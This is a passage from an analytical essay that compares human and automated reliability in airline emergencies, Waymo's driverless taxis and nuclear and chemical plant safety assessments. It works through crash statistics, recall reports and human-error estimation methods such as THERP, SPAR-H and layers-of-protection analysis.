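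*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, examines a milder failure. The shaft driving one generator broke, and an autopilot remained available. Disconnecting the drive prevents further damage and possibly an engine fire, but the crew had to find the checklist for doing so while several warning lights pointed to other checklists.

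| Result | Two pilots | Captain resting at first | One pilot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both failures: landed the aircraft | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Generators: diverted to the airport with the best weather | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Generators: ran off the side of the runway | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Drive shaft: ran the correct checklist before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
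| Drive shaft: lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Every crew landed the aircraft, including those with no autopilot. This is good evidence of versatility, since the automation on board could not have done it, but weaker evidence of reliability. After the double generator failure, every crew's approach was unstable at some point below 1,000 feet, and procedures normally require pilots to abandon an approach that is unstable that low. One pilot flying alone never extended the flaps and touched down at 200 knots instead of about 140. All but one crew lost cabin pressure, and none worked out that they had to restart an air-conditioning unit to restore it, although some pilots said that in a real aircraft their ears would have warned them earlier. Eighteen landings in eighteen attempts are also statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 15 per cent.

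The samples are also too small to show much about the value of the second pilot. Kramer and colleagues write that finding the cause of the drive shaft failure was "two times better" with two pilots on duty. But if one pilot were as good at it as two, the pairs would still lead by four to two or more over a quarter of the time by chance. The results for all six failures also favor two pilots, though. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that two-pilot crews used checklists more consistently and accurately and kept closer to the intended flight path. They also had more experience to draw on. Some remembered the seldom-used airport at Grand Junction, and others used uneven engine thrust to help balance the fuel. The pilots rated flying alone with a failure as unacceptably unsafe, but they were judging an arrangement that could put them out of work.

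None of these runs compared pilots with an automated solver. Etherington and colleagues point out that the 737's cockpit lacks the fault displays and electronic checklists of newer aircraft, which would probably have made the emergency much easier to handle. The crews were therefore partly making up for an old design.

### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore, with 469 people on board. Pieces of a turbine disc tore through the left wing, cutting wires and damaging the fuel, hydraulic, braking and flight-control systems (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2013).

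The A380's monitoring system lists faults in order of priority and displays a procedure for each. Dozens of messages appeared, and the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through them. One procedure dealt with a fuel imbalance between the tanks, but the crew decided not to transfer fuel because they suspected that the debris had damaged the pipes. This was a broken-leg case, because one of the pilots had gone into the cabin to look at the wing and had seen damage that the aircraft had no sensor to detect.

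The program that calculates landing distance also returned no answer when the pilots entered all the faults. They reconsidered the entries and removed those for a wet runway, since the runway was dry. The program then calculated that the aircraft could stop with about 100 metres to spare. Before landing, they tested how the damaged aircraft handled. On the ground, fuel was leaking near very hot brakes and one engine would not shut down. The captain weighed the risk of fire against the injuries people often suffer on escape slides. He kept the passengers on board until firefighters had made the area safer, and nobody was hurt.

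It is hard to imagine a system of that period doing all this, because each step depended on deciding whether a procedure or calculation still applied to an aircraft in this condition. But the crew had unusual advantages. The cockpit held five pilots instead of the usual two or three, because a second captain was assessing the flight's captain and a third was assessing the second. The aircraft stayed controllable, and the crew had about an hour and three quarters before landing. The simulator crews, with one or two pilots and half an hour of battery power, made many more mistakes.

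### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable readings. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier. According to the final report of the French investigation bureau, the BEA (2012), the two co-pilots had valid speed readings again within about a minute. To keep flying, they only had to keep the nose position and engine power roughly as they were.

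Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not diagnose the stall either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

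The design of the warning made recovery harder. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the sensor readings as invalid and silenced the alarm. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose and the alarm came back, as if he had made matters worse. The BEA also found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude or handling unreliable airspeed there.

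The crew was unfamiliar with this situation, but an engineer could easily have automated the response. A program could have held the nose and power steady for a minute, and Boeing's 787 can estimate its airspeed from other sensors when the probes fail. However, the BEA examined more than a dozen earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost their speed readings in cruise, and all of those crews kept control. Measuring how reliably pilots handle this failure requires counting little-known flights like these too, as Holbrook recommends.

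### The 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s. When the nose appeared too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, and it could activate repeatedly. Boeing did not mention MCAS in the pilots' manual.

On 28 October 2018, a badly calibrated angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high, so the flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them, switched off the motor that moves the tail and completed the flight to Jakarta. The next morning, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times, then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft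 dived into the Java Sea, and 189 people died.

The Indonesian investigators' final report (2019) found that the first crew had left the most important symptoms, and how they had dealt with them, out of the aircraft's log. Holbrook's complaint that nobody writes down human successes is usually about statistics, but here the lack of a record meant that mechanics and the next crew didn't have information that could have prevented the accident.

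A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had told airlines about the danger, and the crew did switch off the motor. But they had left the engines at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that adjusts the tail. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The American NTSB later objected that the Ethiopian investigators had said too little about how the crew handled the aircraft, which the NTSB thought the crew could have recovered.

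Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS fault within seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that the simulator tests behind this assumption had included the unwanted tail movement but not the alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off. In the terms of the override test, Boeing assumed a value for *s*, the probability that the person corrects the machine, without measuring it in realistic conditions. The crews had the authority and a switch to override MCAS, but two of the three did not manage it in time. The redesigned software compares both sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too high.

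### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this pattern in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote that designers who automate a job often regard the operator as unreliable, but designers also make errors, which become a major source of trouble. MCAS is a clear example of such errors. Designers also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are usually the hardest.

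The person is then badly placed to do them. Skill at flying by hand fades without practice, and a good autopilot leaves pilots little chance to practise. The operator also needs to know what the system is currently doing, which takes time to work out. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants would arrive a quarter of an hour or more before taking over the controls, to get a feel for the plant. The captain of Air France 447 had to work this out while the aircraft was falling. While the automation is running, the operator has to watch for rare faults, a task that Mackworth's observers did badly.

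Etherington and colleagues report that, in the simulator, a recently hired first officer gave some of the best performances and a captain with many flying hours gave the worst. They concluded that hand-flying takes recent practice, and that long experience does not guarantee it.

Even if automation leaves pilots less practised at taking over, it does not necessarily make flying more dangerous overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots have to take over on 1,000 flights in a million, that they mishandle one takeover in 1,000, and that each mishandled takeover causes an accident. That is one accident per million flights. Better automation then cuts the takeovers to 100. If pilots, through lack of practice, now mishandle one in 200, accidents fall to one per two million flights. If they mishandle one in 50, accidents rise to two per million. Takeovers fall tenfold in both cases, so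 an airline that tracked only takeovers could not tell whether accidents had risen or fallen.

Bainbridge's remedy was training. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in it, because their operators would get the least practice at work. Simulators can supply some of that practice, but they can reproduce only the faults somebody has imagined, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving methods as well as set responses.

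### One pilot awake in the cockpit

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during part of the cruise while the other sleeps, so that airlines could carry fewer pilots on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on this idea and on the more distant possibility of having a single pilot for the whole flight. In 2025 it concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that leaving one pilot alone during the cruise would be as safe as having two on duty. Its main concerns were detecting when a pilot is incapacitated, tiredness, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs such as going to the toilet.

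*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. European guidance already lets a pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, but the proposed rest would last 120 to 150 minutes. Earlier studies suggest that people can stay groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. The simulator experiment did not find that grogginess harmed crews' performance when a fault cut the rest short, although crews found it hard to work as a team again. Many pilots also struggled to keep to a fixed recovery period in an emergency, and thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to sit by while an emergency was under way.

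EASA concluded that evidence was missing, not that the arrangement is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of the systems that would help one pilot hand over to another, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, went further in a paper for ICAO's 42nd Assembly, arguing that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. A study of today's cockpits can't establish that, because the claim covers all future automation.

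In January 2025 EASA moved its target date for a decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that June that the agency wanted more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead. EASA now plans to concentrate on a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness, and to test its benefit on flights with two pilots. This is a cautious way to gather evidence because the pilots can catch the new system's mistakes, but it will be a fair test of flying with fewer pilots only if someone records how often the pilots have to correct it.

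## Driverless cars against human drivers

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has run public taxis without drivers since 2020 on the same streets as millions of human drivers, so the two can be compared. No such comparison is possible for airlines, because none carries passengers without a pilot.

### One fatal error in ten billion decisions

In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), written when driverless cars still had little safety record, Alyssa Vance argued that they were slow to arrive because people are hard to match. The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal error in ten billion decisions. A text-generating model that researchers had trained for reliability failed about once in 33,000 attempts, some 300,000 times as often. Vance attributed the gap to researchers mostly testing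 models on average performance, while a car has to match people's worst-case performance. A test set of 10,000 images is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears once in a million images.

Readers of the essay replied that a driver does not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile. Most decisions are harmless if wrong, because the next one corrects them, as when a driver drifts towards the kerb and steers back. Engineers have also spent a century making roads and cars more forgiving. One reader described tests in which people steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more, because the joystick made it easier to steer too far by accident. Others pointed out that employers and engineers design jobs around the mistakes people make. If people could not drive reliably, motorways would be slower or would not exist.

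In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted human drivers' police-reported crashes in four American urban areas, excluding freeways. Drivers were in about 406 crashes per 100 million miles, of which about two were fatal. At 100 decisions a mile, that is about one crash in 25 million decisions. Most of the gap between that figure and Vance's ten billion comes from low speeds, seat belts, airbags and hospitals, which also protect people in driverless cars. A machine therefore has to crash less often, or less severely, than human drivers over the same miles, rather than make only one bad decision in ten billion.

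### Two comparisons

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 per cent fewer that injured anyone. The published figures imply three crashes causing death or serious injury, compared with 58 expected at the human rate, and about 183 causing any injury, compared with 1,024 expected.

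Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes of the kind a person would have reported to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The driverless rate was 68 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent. The study covers about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

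The main difficulty in both comparisons is that companies and human drivers report different things. During the years the Institute studied, federal rules made companies report almost any contact, including one car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police.

Waymo raises the human crash figure to account for unreported crashes. It takes police records from the counties where it operates, assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes went unreported, and divides the recorded number by 0.68. Without that adjustment, the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries. It also gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

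The Institute instead lowered Waymo's figure. Its researchers read the report of each incident and decided whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, counting doubtful cases as yes. They kept 64 of the 372 crashes that Waymo's driverless cars had on public roads. The result depends heavily on this judgement, because all 372 would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human one. Across all companies, 16 per cent of the reports they rejected mentioned some police involvement. If they were wrong about the same share of Waymo's 308 rejected crashes, its rate would rise to about 2.3, still 44 per cent below the human rate.

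| | Waymo's comparison | The Institute's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 50.0 million, 2021–24 |
| Human drivers | same counties, weighted by where Waymo drives | whole urban areas, unweighted |
| Unreported crashes | raises the human injury figure | drops Waymo's minor crashes |
| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo 0.67, humans 3.77 | Waymo 0.28, humans 1.49 |
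| The same, San Francisco only | Waymo 0.67, humans 6.71 | Waymo 0.31, humans 1.27 |

The two methods give similar estimates of the overall reduction in injury crashes, 82 and 81 per cent, but in San Francisco Waymo's human benchmark is five times the Institute's. Part of the gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the Institute's area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the streets where its taxis are busiest. The Institute found only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco. This may understate the reduction, because it compares driverless cars in the city with people who drove all over the region.

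The Institute's study is independent in its funding and methods, but its data come from the companies. The law requires them to file crash reports, but only Waymo chooses to publish its mileage, so the results don't cover other companies' cars.

### Drunk drivers, newer cars and Austin

Both comparisons exclude freeway driving by Waymo and by humans, which is fair but means that neither measures how well Waymo drives at high speed. Waymo and human drivers may still have used different kinds of roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the Institute's study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human ones. If Waymo drove mostly on slow streets, its crashes would tend to be milder whoever was driving. The researchers could not correct for this because nobody has mileage by speed limit. Waymo's weighting by district should remove some of the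 difference.

Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car and have better brakes and safety features. To see how much this matters, the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain very little of the gap.

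Another objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Some readers of Vance's essay thought a driverless car should have to beat a rested and attentive person. Others answered that its effect on deaths depends on whom it replaces, which might be a sober taxi driver or a drunk who would otherwise have driven home. Nobody has measured the crash rate of attentive drivers on these streets, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But they would match Waymo's rate of 1.28 only if unfit drivers caused more than two-thirds of all human crashes while driving hardly any of the miles. That seems unlikely for ordinary crashes. It is less certain that the cars beat a careful professional at avoiding the worst crashes.

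Many driverless cars are empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash, and this inflates the reduction in injuries. In the Institute's study, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. But Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

In Austin, the Institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate. This figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

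### What the mileage can prove about deaths

Road deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive a long way without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers. If deaths happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5 per cent when λ*n* reaches 3. If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

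Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation for driverless cars in 2016. They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

miles needed without a death = 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of this even if nobody had died. But people have died in crashes that involved its cars. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider. Waymo's cars do not seem to have caused either crash.

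Waymo counts a crash whoever was at fault, as long as something touched the car and the car was not parked in a proper space. Deaths that other drivers cause therefore belong in the count. Leaving them out would be fair only if the human figures also left out every driver hit by someone else, and police records seldom make that possible. Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. It does report three crashes with serious injury or worse, so at most three can have been fatal, unless Waymo is still waiting for a police report on another.

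The table shows what 271.3 million miles can establish for each possible number of fatal crashes.

| Fatal crashes | Highest rate the record allows, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Waymo's cars have been in two fatal crashes, which gives a best estimate of 0.74 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Two crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the true rate could be more than double the national one.

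However, the national figure is a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed, whereas the record counts cars in fatal crashes. In the Institute's four areas, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo would have needed 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower. With two fatal crashes, it needs about 286 million miles, a total it has probably reached since June, but another fatal crash would raise the requirement.

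So the mileage does not yet prove much directly about deaths. The stronger evidence is that the cars had 3 crashes with serious injury or worse, when 58 were expected. Even allowing for chance, that is a reduction of at least 87 per cent if the benchmark is right. Deaths usually fall along with serious injuries, but they might not if the cars had a rare fault that was nearly always fatal. Vance worried about this kind of failure in systems that are almost always safe.

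### School buses, roadworks and floods

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, attributes the error to a software update in August. The software had a rule against obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how it predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus and prioritized moving out of the way over staying still.

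The faulty software was on 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It finished installing a correction on 17 November. A week later, the regulator emailed Waymo to ask about a letter in which Austin's school district listed 19 violations (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district wanted the cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

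The correction does not seem to have been enough. In November 2026 the regulator opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 cars. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents under examination happened after the date Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo looked at how often they do before deciding on the recall, but the recall report gives no rate for human drivers or Waymo's cars.

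Stopped school buses are a familiar case that the designers had planned for, but an update to another part of the software undid their work. Freeway roadworks come closer to a case the cars could not recognise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and began to resume it on 25 June, after updating the software. The crash comparisons do not include these events because they exclude freeways.

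One reader of Vance's essay had suggested that people avoid catastrophe by slowing down when they see something they don't understand. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo on a 40-mile-an-hour road detected flood water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

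### The power cut and the people on call

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, Waymo said these requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed.

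Waymo's own data showed nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some cars must have stopped more than once, because the company had only about 1,000 in the city. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. San Francisco told the state regulator that its emergency dispatchers also waited a long time to reach Waymo.

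When a Waymo car cannot classify something with enough confidence, it sends a question to remote staff. They answer but do not normally steer, and the car goes on driving itself. Waymo's safety record therefore reflects the performance of cars with human help available.

This arrangement lets a few people apply their versatility to many cars, but it depends on the cars not all needing help at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people look after 1,000 cars and that each answer takes a minute. If every car asks for help once an hour, about 17 of the 40 are busy at any moment. In a power cut, a car might need help after every ten minutes of driving. The 1,000 cars would then send 6,000 requests an hour if they all kept moving, but the staff can answer only 2,400. Even though the staff are as good at the job as before, the queue grows until 600 cars are stopped and blocking the road.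 The other 400 then send as many requests as the staff can answer, and each car drives for ten minutes and waits for fifteen.

Remote staff also can't help with an error if the car doesn't request help. At the roadworks, nothing triggered a request from cars that did not detect the closure. In the override test, *s* is the chance that a person corrects the machine when it is wrong, and it is close to zero for errors the machine makes with high confidence.

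Putting a person in every car might not solve this, because people are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and investigators found that the safety driver at the wheel had been looking at her phone.

### Whether the failures outweigh the gain

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, said people should judge these cars by data over millions of miles and not by one incident or viral video, according to Smart Cities Dive. He is right about most of the failures above, because Waymo's crash count already includes any collision they caused on an ordinary street. It also includes a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries. The failures would cancel the average gain only if they had caused about 55 serious injuries or deaths that the count leaves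 out, and there is no sign of anything close to that.

But the count excludes freeways and any harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. It also can't include a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after the San Francisco power cut, regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

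Driverless cars share software, so many can fail at once, and an average hides this risk. Suppose each of 1,000 human drivers has a one-in-1,000 chance of blocking a junction in an emergency. On average, one of them will. If 1,000 driverless cars share a fault that has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping them all, the average is also one. But an ambulance can drive round one stopped car, and it may not get past hundreds. Shared software also makes ordinary errors easier to correct, because one update can reach every car within days, which is not possible with human drivers.

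Waymo's figures imply about 30 fewer crashes with serious injury or death over 82 million miles in the San Francisco area than human drivers would have had. An earthquake in which stalled cars led to 30 more serious injuries or deaths would cancel that benefit. Nobody has published an estimate of how likely this is. Still, the risk would be a poor reason to go back to human drivers on ordinary days, because the company could reduce it more directly, for example by having cars park themselves when a district loses power.

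On present evidence, the average gain is larger than the harm from these failures, at least for Waymo's cars on city streets. The evidence also supports letting the machine drive while people decide where and when it may do so. Waymo's staff did this when they suspended service in the power cut, closed the freeways to their cars and kept them off roads that might flood. Each time, though, they acted only after cars had failed. Under Koopman's demand, the company would have to work out its response to an earthquake before one happens.

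## Nuclear and chemical plants: how engineers put a number on the human operator

Regulators of nuclear and chemical plants ask for an advance estimate of how often the safeguards will fail. Engineers produce it by multiplying failure probabilities for valves, automatic shutdown systems and people, all expressed in the same unit, failures per demand.

### Multiplying a base rate of error

The figure for human error comes from *human reliability analysis*. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) described its best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst splits a job into small steps, looks up an error probability for each step and adjusts it for the conditions. The final edition, from 1983, gives an error rate of about 3 in 1,000 both for misreading a dial and for picking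 the wrong switch from a row of similar ones. A job with both steps, and no chance to correct a mistake, fails about 6 times in 1,000. Many of the handbook's values came from expert judgement or from work outside nuclear plants.

One error can make the next more likely. If the second step depends heavily on the first, THERP raises the second step's error probability from *p* to (1 + *p*)/2, which is at least a half.

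The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long used a shorter method, SPAR-H, with only two base values: 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, explain that the action value covers simple acts such as pressing a button, and the diagnosis value covers all the thinking, including the decision to act. They expect analysts to include both in nearly every case. The analyst then multiplies each base value by factors for eight conditions. The table gives some of the factors.

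| Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Barely enough time | × 10 | × 10 |
| Far more time than needed | × 0.1 or less | × 0.1 or less |
| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Highly complex task | × 5 | × 5 |
| Little training or experience | × 10 | × 3 |
| Missing or misleading instruments | × 50 | × 50 |

Suppose a crew has to find a leak under high stress, the diagnosis is highly complex, and time and training are normal:

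diagnosis = 0.01 × 2 (stress) × 5 (complexity) × 1 (time) × 1 (training) = 0.1

If closing the valve is simple but stressful, the action adds 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, so the crew fails about one time in ten. With little training and barely enough time, the diagnosis figure becomes 0.01 × 2 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 10, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses

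corrected probability = *p* × *m* ÷ (*p* × (*m* − 1) + 1)

where *p* is the base value and *m* is the product of the factors. This multiplies the odds of failure by *m* instead of the probability, and gives 0.91.

The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst classifies the conditions. A complex job also takes longer, so an analyst could count the same difficulty under both complexity and time and make the estimate up to ten times too high. Whaley and colleagues warn against this and ask analysts to decide which of the two is making the job hard.

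### Estimates against real crews

The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) is the best test of these methods. Fourteen licensed crews dealt with faults in a full-scale reactor simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, who had not seen the results, predicted how often the crews would fail.

In one fault, a burst tube leaked radioactive water into a steam generator, and the crew had to identify and isolate the generator in time. By the NRC's count, all 14 crews did this in the ordinary version. When the radiation readings that normally identify the generator were also missing, 7 of the 14 failed.

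The analysts' estimates for a single task in these scenarios differed by up to a factor of about 100, even after the NRC set aside the highest and lowest. Many estimates for the hardest tasks were too low. Some analysts had assumed that a crew following the right written procedure would have no further diagnosis to do. No method gave consistently cautious estimates, so a regulator can't rely on any one of them to err on the safe side.

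Another scenario cut off the water supply to the steam generators. The crews had to start an emergency method of cooling before the generators boiled dry, but two of the three level readings were false. Seven of the ten crews whose results the NRC could use missed this deadline. They were absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water and didn't question the levels. Yet all seven started the emergency cooling before the core would have been damaged. Most analysts had underestimated the chance that crews who missed the deadline would still prevent core damage, because they used THERP's rule that one failure makes the next more likely. These analysts gave too little weight to the new information the crews received as the plant's condition changed.

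The study provides little information about easy tasks. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.01 to 13 per cent. By the rule of three, showing that crews fail less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or more than 200 per crew.

A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, separately considers detection, understanding, decision-making, execution, and coordination between teams. This should make it harder to overlook the crew's thinking, but the thousands of trials are still missing.

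### Three safeguards on a fuel tank

Chemical engineers often use a simpler calculation, *layers-of-protection analysis*. They take one possible cause of an accident, estimate how often it occurs, and multiply that frequency by each safeguard's *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when needed.

Suppose the system that controls the level in a fuel tank fails once in ten years. An operator should then hear an alarm and close the inlet valve, but fails one time in ten. If the level keeps rising, an automatic *trip* closes a second valve, but fails one time in a hundred:

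0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one overflow in 10,000 years

Without the operator there would be one overflow in 1,000 years, and without the trip one in 100.

The international standard IEC 61508 sorts automatic safety systems into four bands, called *safety integrity levels*. For systems that have to act no more than about once a year, the bands are:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
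|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The operator in the example is therefore only as reliable as the worst system in the lowest band. But the trip's reliability also depends on people, because someone has to test it. If a trip breaks once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, it will have been broken for about six months when they find the fault. Its probability of failure on demand is then roughly 0.02 × ½ = 0.01. If they test it only every five years, that probability rises to about 0.05.

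Before engineers assume that the operator will fail only one time in ten, they usually require a clear alarm that does not depend on the equipment that has failed. The operator must also have written instructions, training in how to follow them, and enough time to work out what is wrong, reach the valve and close it. A widely used 2001 guide from the American Center for Chemical Process Safety gives this figure for a simple, well-documented action with ten minutes to respond.

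Some companies have claimed much more reliable operators. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes problems that British regulators found in the analyses fuel companies had submitted for their tanks. Some companies claimed that an operator would fail only once in 1,000 times, which specialists at the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), considered a very low rate that needed strong evidence. One engineer did not know where his company's figures came from, only that it had always used them. In the tank example, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would change the result from one overflow in 10,000 years to one in a million years, with no change to the tank or the operator's job.

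People can also start the overflow. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance published in 2009 by a group from British industry and its regulators, points out that equipment fails at a rate per year, while people fail at a rate per task. Suppose staff fill a tank 100 times a year, for 876 hours in total, a tenth of the year. A gauge that fails once in ten years will fail during filling once in 100 years, and failures between fillings do no harm if staff check the gauge before they start. A person who makes a mistake in only one filling in 1,000 will make one every ten years. The most cautious approach in the guidance does not count on that person to respond to the alarm afterwards, because someone who has misunderstood the situation may misunderstand the alarm too.

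### When two safeguards share a sensor

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the operator's alarm and the trip use the same level sensor, which accounts for 8 of the trip's 10 failures in every 1,000 demands. When the sensor fails, the operator hears no alarm and the trip doesn't close the valve. The chance that both safeguards fail is then

0.008 + 0.992 × 0.1 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0082

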